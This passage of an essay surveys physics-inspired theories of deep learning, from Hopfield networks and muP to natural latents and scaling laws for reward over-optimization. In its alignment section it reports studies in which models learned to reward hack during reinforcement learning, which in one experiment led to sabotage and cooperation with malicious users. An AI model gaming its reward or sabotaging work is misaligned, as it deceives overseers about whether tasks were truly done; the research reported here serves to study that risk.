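With several patterns, the weights for each are added together. Neurons then update one at a time. Each adds up the other neurons' states, multiplied by the weights, and takes the sign of the total. This never increases the energy:

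E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

Suppose a network of four neurons stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). If it starts from the damaged version (+1, +1, −1, +1), the fourth neuron receives −1 from each of the others. The total is −3, so the neuron switches to −1, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy from 0 to −6. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) compares this process to rolling downhill, with a memory at the bottom of each slope.

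Spin-glass theory then provided a numerical prediction as well as an analogy. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated that a large network can store about 0.138 random patterns per neuron, or about 138 patterns in a network of 1,000 neurons. Above that limit, recall collapses abruptly. Hopfield's simulations had suggested a limit of about 0.15. The theory could be this precise because the network obeys the model's equations exactly, whereas a market or a cell only resembles its model.

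Parisi received half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and two climate scientists shared the other half. The 2024 prize went to Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had developed the Boltzmann machine, a related network whose neurons switch at random with probabilities taken from statistical physics. The prizes vindicate the physics of disordered systems more than the Santa Fe Institute, which did not exist when Parisi and Hopfield did this work. Shun'ichi Amari had proposed a similar memory network before Hopfield, in 1972.

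Quanta Magazine is partly right to credit the theory of spin glasses with ultimately sparking today's AI revolution. Hopfield revived interest in neural networks and drew physicists to them. But today's language models learn by gradient descent, and the method for calculating the gradient through many layers came from elsewhere. Seppo Linnainmaa published its general form in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it for neural networks in 1986.

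### Incentives in deep learning research

Deep learning attracts physicists for some of the same reasons complexity science did. Small experiments are cheap, code is easy to share, and the subject has money and prestige. The important difference is that a computer experiment on a neural network is an experiment on the real thing, so researchers rarely lack facts. A simulated market may leave out whatever makes real markets crash, but a small trained network is a real network, even if it turns out to be a poor guide to larger ones.

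They also have benchmarks, shared tests on which anyone can compare methods. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, and most of the field changed its methods within a few years. Complexity science never had a comparable test that could decide between rival theories. Benchmarks can mislead if researchers tune their methods to one set of questions. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked for this problem by collecting new images for the same contest. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too.

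But a benchmark measures whether a method works, not whether anyone has explained it correctly. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, made this complaint in December 2017 when he accepted an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences, and said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists had found useful ways to make glass and dyes, but they also believed they could turn other metals into gold. One of his examples was batch normalization, a common way of rescaling signals during training. Engineers said it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable, but they had hardly any evidence for this.

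Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. Mitchell had used the same history to defend complexity science, but it suits deep learning better, because deep learning already had an invention that worked. That history doesn't excuse a false explanation, though. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the usual explanation of batch normalization, which is that it helps by stabilizing the distributions of layer inputs. They added noise that made the distributions less stable than in an ordinary network, and training still went about as well as with normal batch normalization, so stability probably wasn't why it helped. That test took months, while complexity scientists argued about the edge of chaos for years.

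Conference reviewing gives researchers little reason to do such tests. Most deep learning papers go through a few large conferences, where reviewers have only weeks to judge several papers each. Comparing two benchmark scores is much quicker than checking an explanation. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. In 2014 the organizers of NIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. A repeat in 2021 gave similar results.

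Commercial incentives partly make up for this. A company that relies on a wrong scaling law can waste a very expensive training run, as DeepMind found when Gopher turned out to be too large for its training data. Nobody lost comparable sums by getting the exponent for patents in cities wrong. But a company has less reason to publish what it learns. OpenAI, for example, withheld the size, architecture and training data of GPT-4 in 2023, so outsiders could not test a theory on it as they had tested the Chinchilla formula. Companies would pay to use the scientific theory of training that Simon and colleagues called for in 2026, but outside researchers can check such a theory fully only on smaller or more open models.

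## Learning mechanics and other proposed theories of deep learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues argue that pieces of such a theory already exist. The theory, which they call learning mechanics, would predict averages and other summary statistics of a network's training, representations, final weights and performance, but would not account for every weight. The name comes from an analogy with moving objects, in which training moves a network through the space of possible parameter values and the gradient acts as the force.

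The paper sets seven standards for the theory. It should follow from the basic rules of training, be quantitative, and hold up in experiments. It should also cover training, representations and weights together, be simple enough to give insight, be useful to engineers, and have clearly stated limits. Simon and colleagues expect it to fail for many small or specially built networks, and they accept this to get a simple account of the networks people care about.

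They offer five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics:

| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases with exact solutions | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Informative limits | Infinite width | The thermodynamic limit |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, sharpness near 2/η | The laws of Kepler and Ohm |
| Settings whose effects theorists can separate | Learning rate and width | The Reynolds number, which predicts whether flow in a pipe is smooth or turbulent |
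| Universal behaviour | Similar representations in different networks | Critical phenomena |

Some of these lines of evidence are stronger than others. An empirical law or a shared behaviour shows only that there is something to explain. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, and theorists have only partly explained why. Complexity science also had many regularities, from Kleiber's law to the sizes of towns, and many never led to an accepted theory. The case for learning mechanics is stronger where someone has derived a result and then checked it on real networks.

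### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear rule, so it can compute no more than a single layer and has little practical use. But its output depends on products of weights from different layers, which makes its training much more complicated than a single layer's. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for this training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

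In the simplest case, the network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct answer is s times the input. The loss is ½(s − ab)². With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t counts passes through the training data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows a single equation:

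τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Biologists use the same equation for a population with a limited food supply. At first u grows exponentially, but it starts so small that the growth is barely noticeable. It then rises quickly and levels off at s.

A real dataset has many patterns to learn. Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate components, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one in the outputs. The strength s of a component measures how strong that link is. Under their assumptions, every component follows the equation above independently of the others. If two components with strengths 4 and 1 both start at u = 0.001, the network has learned this much of each:

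| Time | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1τ | 43% | 0.7% |
| 1.5τ | 98% | 2% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% |

The strong component is half learned after 1.04τ and the weak one after 3.45τ, or about 1,040 and 3,450 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.001. The squared error starts at 17, drops to about 1 by 1.5τ, falls slowly, and then drops again towards zero. A smooth learning rule therefore produces a plateau and a second fall, much like the stages seen in the training of small transformers.

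This order comes from having more than one layer. In a single layer, each weight would follow τ dw/dt = s − w, and both components would be half learned after 0.69τ.

Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs were uncorrelated and that the components did not interfere with each other at the start of training. They then dropped the second assumption and tested the solution on 32 items with 1,000 features each, related to one another in a branching hierarchy. Linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. So did a nonlinear network, although they warned that this result probably depends on the task.

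Many other nonlinear networks learn simple functions before complicated ones. Simon and colleagues mention a hypothesis that this order helps networks perform well on new data, because it separates real patterns from noise. The hypothesis is plausible, but the exact solution does not establish it for networks that can learn more than linear functions.

### Lazy and rich training

The infinite-width theory of untrained networks does not cover training. How a network changes during training depends on how it adds up the contributions of its neurons.

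Suppose a network's output is the sum of contributions from N neurons, divided by √N. At first the contributions have random signs and largely cancel, so the output has a size of about 1. Training can push them all in the same direction. If each contribution changes by δ, the output changes by Nδ/√N, or √N·δ. To change the output by 1, each contribution therefore has to change by only 1/√N, which is 0.01 in a layer of 10,000 neurons. In a very wide network, the output can change as much as the task requires while the individual neurons hardly change, which researchers call lazy training.

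Lazy training is simple enough to solve. Let ∇f(x) be the list of slopes of the network's output for input x with respect to each parameter. The *neural tangent kernel* compares these lists for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

If the network's answer for x′ is too low by e, one training step on x′ changes its answer for x by ηe·K(x, x′), where η is the learning rate. The kernel measures how much learning from one example affects the answer to another. It differs from the kernel that describes an untrained network's outputs, which only measures how those outputs vary together. In lazy training, the slopes stay almost constant, so the kernel does too. Theorists can then calculate the whole course of training, the expected error on new data, and which functions a given architecture learns easily.

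But a lazy network never develops new features, because its internal representations barely change during training. Theories of lazy training therefore often overestimate how much data real networks need.

Theorists found another limit by dividing the sum by N instead of √N. A change of δ in every contribution now changes the output by only δ, so the neurons have to change substantially no matter how many there are. Lavie and colleagues explain that in this "rich" regime the kernel adapts during training to the function the network is learning, which can greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

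Simon and colleagues reproduced a 2019 experiment that shows both regimes in a small network. They trained a "student" network with 200 neurons to imitate a "teacher" with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. They compare this to a material under stress, which springs back after a small force but changes its internal structure under a large one.

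The lazy theory may still apply to fine-tuning, in which a trained language model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. Recent evidence suggests that this stage is nearly lazy. Explaining the initial training, in which the model develops most of its features, requires a theory of the rich regime, which theorists have solved exactly in only a few special cases.

### One learning rate for networks of every width

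The study of these limits has also produced a practical method for choosing the learning rate, which engineers must set before training. The best value usually changes with the size of the network, and trying many values on a very large one costs too much. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to make the best value nearly the same for small and large models, so engineers can search for it on a small one.

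They explain the problem with a linear network that has one input, n hidden neurons and one output. Call the list of first-layer weights U and the list of output weights V. In the standard set-up, the weights in U have a typical size of 1 and those in V a typical size of 1/√n, so the output starts at an ordinary size. A training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the error. The new output then contains this term:

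θ U·U ≈ θn

The first step therefore changes the output by about 256θ in a network with 256 hidden neurons and by about 8,192θ in one with 8,192. Initializing the network at the boundary between order and chaos does not prevent this growth, because it controls the size of signals only before training.

The maximal update parameterization, or μP, changes how the starting weights and learning rates depend on width. In this example it reduces the typical size of the weights in V to 1/n, divides their learning rate by n, and multiplies the learning rate of U by n. The large term becomes θ(U·U)/n, which is about θ. The matching term from the change in U is also about θ, so the first step changes the output by about 2θ at any width. Similar rules make each of the other layers contribute to learning at a rate that does not depend on width.

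Yang and colleagues tested this on networks that classify small photographs. With the standard set-up, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network trained the widest one very poorly or not at all. With μP, the best rate was the same at widths of 128 and 8,192. Transformers behaved the same way, and with μP the wider ones always did better.

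They then applied the method to language models. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run. They also tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The resulting model also beat the published results, and the tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

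Some settings do not transfer, including those for dropout and other methods that limit overfitting. The mathematical argument covers only width, and the evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training length comes from experiments on transformers. Simon and colleagues add that a theory of infinitely wide networks does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. Later research suggests that a few statistics of the network, which largely determine the best settings, converge quickly as width grows.

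*Quick Paper Review*, an online critical response to Simon and colleagues, accepts μP as the notable exception in a field with few practical results. It adds that engineers could have found such rules by trial and error or from simple toy models. That is true, and the linear network above is one such model. But a theory is successful if it yields a useful rule from a few lines of algebra, and the same analysis also explains why the standard set-up fails.

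### Statistics, information theory and interpretability

Other researchers use statistical learning theory to study when a model that fits its training data will also predict new data well. Classically, a model with more parameters than data points should fit the noise and predict badly, yet large networks often predict well.

Lavie and colleagues show how this can happen by fitting polynomials to noisy points from a smooth curve. As they add terms, the error on new points falls at first, rises to a peak when there are as many terms as points, and then falls again. Beyond the peak, infinitely many polynomials pass through all the noisy points, and the error on new points depends on which one gradient descent finds.

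A smaller example shows how gradient descent reaches one solution among many. Suppose that a model predicts 2β₁ + β₂, and the only data point is 5. If both parameters start at zero, the slope for β₁ is always twice the slope for β₂, so training ends at β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1. Of all the solutions that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squared parameters. The larger feature supplies 4 of the 5. In the polynomial example, the simplest terms are the larger features, so gradient descent uses them to fit the curve and leaves the complicated terms mostly for the noise.

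Here, answering the statistical question requires studying the training process, as Simon and colleagues say it generally must. They make the same point about information theory, which treats learning as compression. A network that has found the regularities in its data can store them in far less space than the data themselves, and should do well on new examples that share them. Neither approach yet explains how a particular architecture and training method produce such a network. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* also argues that a purely statistical view misses crucial aspects of deep learning's success.

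Singular learning theory has much the same aim as learning mechanics but uses different mathematics. Mechanistic interpretability instead aims to identify components, such as induction heads, that do particular jobs in trained networks. Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics the physics of deep learning, mechanistic interpretability its biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals its psychology.

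They want to use the physics to examine assumptions that interpretability researchers often take for granted. These researchers tend to assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs, and that a few identifiable parts of the network do a given job. They also tend to assume that any one feature matters for only a small share of inputs, and that networks build complicated computations from simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. Interpretability research gives theorists well-defined things to explain, such as why networks that learn modular arithmetic represent numbers as angles.

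Anderson's argument for separate sciences also suggests that even a complete theory of training might leave interpretability researchers with most of their present work. *Quick Paper Review* points out that learning mechanics does not try to find the algorithm inside a particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one. In the discussion after the review, the reviewer argues that some very simple models of superposition have been more productive than the rest of deep learning theory. They led to tools that separate a network's overlapping features, and at least one leading AI company uses these tools in production.

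### Are neural networks easier to explain?

Simon and colleagues base much of their optimism on deep learning's known rules, complete measurements and repeatable experiments. Few other complex systems offer even one of these advantages.

Knowing the rules helps less than it seems to, though, as the long wait for an explanation of superconductivity shows. The update rule also depends on the training data, through every gradient. In a deep linear network, a short list of strengths captures everything about the data that matters for training. Nobody has found such a list for the text used to train language models.

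Researchers who can measure everything in a network still have to work out what to calculate from the measurements. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most summary statistics of a network follow no simple law, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to define a feature, and they have reached different conclusions about whether networks converge on the same representations because they used different measures of similarity.

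Small experiments are easy to repeat, but a company may train its largest model only once. To deal with size, Simon and colleagues propose the *Discretization Hypothesis*, which says that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. If so, finite size should save computation but generally make a network perform worse. Researchers could refute the hypothesis by finding a general benefit of finite size that they cannot obtain any other way. Much of the theory assumes this hypothesis, but nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

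Another advantage of neural networks, which may matter more than the rest, is that engineers can change them to suit the theory. Biologists could not alter mammals to fit the infinite limit of the WBE model. But when the standard network set-up behaved badly at large widths, Yang and colleagues rescaled the weights and learning rates so that the networks approached a well-behaved limit.

The results above fit Shalizi's remark in *The Genealogy of Complexity* that physicists' methods had succeeded on things that are themselves toy models, such as neural networks. Shalizi wrote this in 2003, when networks were small and usually learned narrow tasks. The equations of a large language model are still simple, but it learns from text about markets, organisms and everything else people write about. The success of physics on toy models is therefore a good reason to expect a theory of how networks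 train, but a much weaker reason to expect one of what they learn.

### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only recently, so theorists now have new phenomena to explain and can test their ideas quickly. The field has also attracted many more people, and most major sciences took decades to develop. Defenders of complexity science have asked for patience on similar grounds, but deep learning theorists can point to a few predictions that came true, such as where sharpness levels off when the learning rate changes. *Quick Paper Review* criticizes most of the research for explaining facts people already knew.

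A related objection is that theorists understand only toy settings, very far from a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of such a model will take a long time, but they expect "local theories" of single parts of the process to be useful much sooner. Besides μP, they mention theoretically motivated training methods and ways to trace a model's answers to particular training examples. A modest example is the rule that doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while taking half as many steps leaves the path of ordinary small-batch gradient descent nearly unchanged. Theorists have explained this rule by treating training as a continuous process with random noise. For methods that adjust their own step sizes, they derived a different rule, in which the learning rate should grow as the square root of the batch size.

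The reviewer has talked to deep learning engineers and reports that academic theories of this kind have not been useful for language models in practice. This evidence is informal, but it is a fair challenge to a paper that lists usefulness among its standards. Simon and colleagues also count scaling laws among the useful theories. Developers certainly rely on scaling laws, but these are measurements more than theory.

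Others object that the field needs a theory of data instead of learning mechanics. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. No learning method can do well on completely arbitrary data, so networks must exploit something that real datasets have in common. Candidates include power laws, structure at many scales, and larger patterns built from smaller ones. But no one has combined these into a theory that predicts what a network will learn from a given dataset, and the paper lists this as an open problem.

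A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* considers this the main gap. The commenter argues that the mathematics of training is now so sophisticated that its failure to explain leading models suggests the answer is in the data. In the commenter's example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, yet nobody knows how to derive that from the three tasks' loss functions. The reviewer replies that the learning method must matter too, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

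The two positions disagree less than they seem to. The reader also compares networks with materials. Almost any substance behaves like a gas under the right conditions, but whether a piece of metal breaks can depend on the flaws in that piece. Existing theory of deep learning mostly covers general properties, like gas behavior, including stable signals and learning rates. Many of the properties people most want to predict, such as which abilities a model will have, may depend on details of the data, as fracture depends on flaws.

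### AI as a theorist

Simon and colleagues also discuss the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. They reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI rather than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand themselves. The reviewer finds this their weakest reply, largely because of doubts about how useful present theory is.

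Later events have strengthened the objection. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, on how much coding agents speed up its own AI research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

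Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks on monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those on complex code for running finished models. OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' scientific judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that the company's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

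Academic scientists work with AI in a similar way. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it what to investigate when looking for a research direction, but for a specific research question they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked for help improving it. They followed up on about a third of its answers, and more often when the task required more expertise.

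So far, people and AI are working together, as Simon and colleagues expected, but it is unclear how long this will last. They hope their ten open problems will be solved within a decade, while the agents' success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Deep learning theory may also be easier to automate than most sciences, for the same reasons that it is easier to study. An agent needs no laboratory to propose a law, train a hundred small networks and compare the results with the prediction.

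Someone would still have to check the results. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Experiments would expose many such errors in a theory of training, since a wrong formula would usually give wrong predictions, but they would not make the theory easier to understand. An AI system could meet the standard of prediction without meeting the standard of insight if its equations predicted training very accurately but no person could follow them.

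## General theories in AI alignment

Alignment researchers want a theory that predicts what a model will try to do, whether it will still do so in situations unlike its training, and how often it will do something seriously harmful. Average loss, which scaling laws predict well, is a poor guide to all of these. Suppose one response in a million is harmful, and its tokens each have a loss 5 higher than usual. That raises the average loss by 0.000005, far less than the standard error of about 0.03 on E, the irreducible loss in the Chinchilla formula.

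Researchers also cannot yet infer a model's wider behaviour from one kind of misbehaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated an Anthropic experiment with openly available models. During reinforcement learning, the models consistently learned to reward hack, or earn a high score without doing the task as intended. In the original experiment, learning to reward hack had also led to sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The new models misbehaved badly on some tests but not on others, and no theory predicted which.

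Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to improve safety by identifying the variables that matter in large models and by giving interpretability research firmer foundations. But they place it farthest from the study of a model's goals, and consider it too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself. For example, the difference between a cat and a dog is very hard to write as a formula over pixels. The safety benefit therefore depends on interpretability researchers connecting quantities such as sharpness to a model's goals, which they have not yet done.

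Other theories start closer to behaviour. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about the concepts a system forms, and the law of reward over-optimization is about the damage from training on an imperfect measure of what people want.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds, including AI systems, tend to form the same concepts when they learn about the same world. If so, researchers could look inside a network for a concept such as "injured" and expect to find roughly the one people use. There is some overlap in which inputs different neural networks represent as similar, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular human concept will have a close match in a network.

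In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when such a guarantee exists. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once you know Λ, learning about one part gives you no further information about the other. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. You can measure it in either of two distant regions, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one region tells you nothing more about those in the other. If Λ is only whether the gas is above 20 degrees, it satisfies redundancy but not mediation,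 because the exact temperature still links the regions. A list of every molecule in the first region satisfies mediation but not redundancy.

The main theorem is that if one agent's latent is natural and the other agent's latent also mediates, the second latent must determine the first. Because the second latent mediates between the two parts, X₁ and X₂, it must capture everything they have in common. That includes the natural latent, which can be computed from either part. The converse also holds. The second agent could use X₁ itself as its latent, or X₂, since each of them mediates. A concept is therefore guaranteed to translate only if it can be computed from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

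The result also holds approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The more common side in the first batch is nearly redundant, since knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about it (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

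This is a theorem with clear conditions, which Holland lacked for complex adaptive systems. But Wentworth and Lorell only prove what follows if natural latents exist. They do not show that natural latents are common, and they report no experiments on neural networks. The studies of shared representations do not provide this evidence either, because they measure whether two networks treat the same inputs as similar without testing whether any variable meets the theorem's two conditions. A direct test would be to pick a concept, measure how nearly it meets the conditions, and check whether the resulting error bound holds between two trained networks.

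The assumption of equal predictions is also a problem for alignment. It need only hold for the two parts in question, but people most want to translate the concepts of systems that predict the world better than they do. A system can also share people's concepts without sharing their goals, just as a con artist may understand exactly what a victim wants.

### The law of reward over-optimization

To train a chatbot, developers often collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and train a reward model to predict those judgments. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, too much of this training can make the responses worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

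Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "true" source of rewards. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels.

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence measures how far this shifts the distribution of responses from the original. For best-of-n it is:

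KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward follows:

R = d(a − bd)

The slope of R is a − 2bd, so the true reward peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.2, and measure reward in standard deviations above the original model's average:

| Responses n | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
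| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred responses, and the decline after the peak is slow. But the peak is very sensitive to b. If b is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the best n falls from about 1,400 to 43.

For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better:

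R = d(α − β ln d)

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning also moves a model much farther from the original than the other method does for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method can't be used to set a safe distance for the other. Gao and colleagues therefore accept that KL divergence is not a general measure of the amount of optimization.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held. Few candidate laws in complexity science ever passed such a test of advance prediction, though this one extended the distance d only from about 2.4 to 3.2. The constants a and b also changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so the peak can be predicted for proxies of other sizes. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance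 as one with 1.2 billion, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues suggest a partial explanation for the constants. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise both follow bell curves. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward. Such noise slows progress but never reverses it. They attribute the decline in true reward, and so the constant b, mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

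Fresh data should therefore delay the decline. If developers collect new judgments and retrain the proxy in k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, the reinforcement learning formula gives a total of:

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain of βd·ln k assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Two other limits of the law are more serious. It does not cover the gap between what human judges choose and what people want. It also describes models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that it may not hold for models that can.

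### Later tests of the law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula had half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for a theoretical reason for the single peak. They present a theorem that under best-of-n the average true reward changes direction at most once, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. An imperfect proxy therefore does not always cause a decline, contrary to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which treats an eventual drop in quality as certain.

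The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose responses are worth 1 if their proxy score is between the 60th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.10 for n = 1, 0.13 for n = 2, 0.03 for n = 10 and 0.63 for n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds if true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. Khalaf and colleagues use the single peak in average true reward in a practical method for choosing n, which needs some true scores as well as proxy scores.

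Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable reward depends on the number of human comparisons, M. They treat the quality of responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N). Since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, they cannot help anyone find a response better than the best of those. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain from training is at most:

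σ√(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The practical advice is to let the KL divergence grow in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The benefit of more data grows very slowly, since √(ln M) rises by only 40 per cent as the number of comparisons, M, goes from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiments.

The measured peaks fitted this curve closely, but the evidence for its exact form is weaker. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and ln M 99.0 per cent, and with noisy labels ln M did slightly better. The square root fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies, in tests without noise. The bound also levels off but never falls, so it explains diminishing returns but not the decline. The "true" reward was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Aouad and colleagues study a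 related idealized model and conclude that an agent pursuing such an objective over a large enough range of outcomes very probably ends in catastrophe.

A case from legal reasoning suggests that the constants can vary widely. *Better Call Reward* (2026) compared a model's proxy reward with its accuracy on 84 legal questions early in reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, and d was below 0.09. If accuracy peaked at all, it did so far earlier than in the example above. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers had changed from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

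Over-optimization is thus a widespread pattern with a useful formula, but a developer has to measure the formula's constants for each task. Measuring them requires a trustworthy judge, which may not exist for the tasks that worry alignment researchers most.

### Warnings from complexity science

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drew a different lesson from complexity science. In their 2022 essay *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, they argued that AI models and the organizations that build them are both complex systems, so nobody can make them safe by analysing the parts in advance. They borrowed from safety engineering, which looks for the causes of accidents in budgets, competitive pressure and workplace culture as well as in the component that broke. They also recommended spreading research over many approaches. Hendrycks's later textbook adds general lessons, including that a safe system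 may become unsafe when enlarged, and that complex systems that work have usually grown out of simpler ones that worked.

The evidence for this advice is uneven. The warning about size has good support from work on neural networks, including Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies. The advice on workplace culture rests on accident investigations, such as the inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, before which managers had overruled engineers' warnings about the rocket's seals. Spreading research over many approaches makes sense whenever nobody knows which will work, with or without a theory of complex systems. The lesson about simple beginnings has the weakest support, because it comes mostly from anecdotes and one can nearly always find a simpler ancestor of a working system.

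Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen made a similar argument about regulation in *Lessons from Complex Systems Science for AI Governance* (2025). They point to feedback loops, such as training models on text from other models, and to failures that could spread from AI systems to connected infrastructure. They propose that regulators act early and in ways they can scale up, build institutions that adapt, and set risk thresholds that trigger a response.

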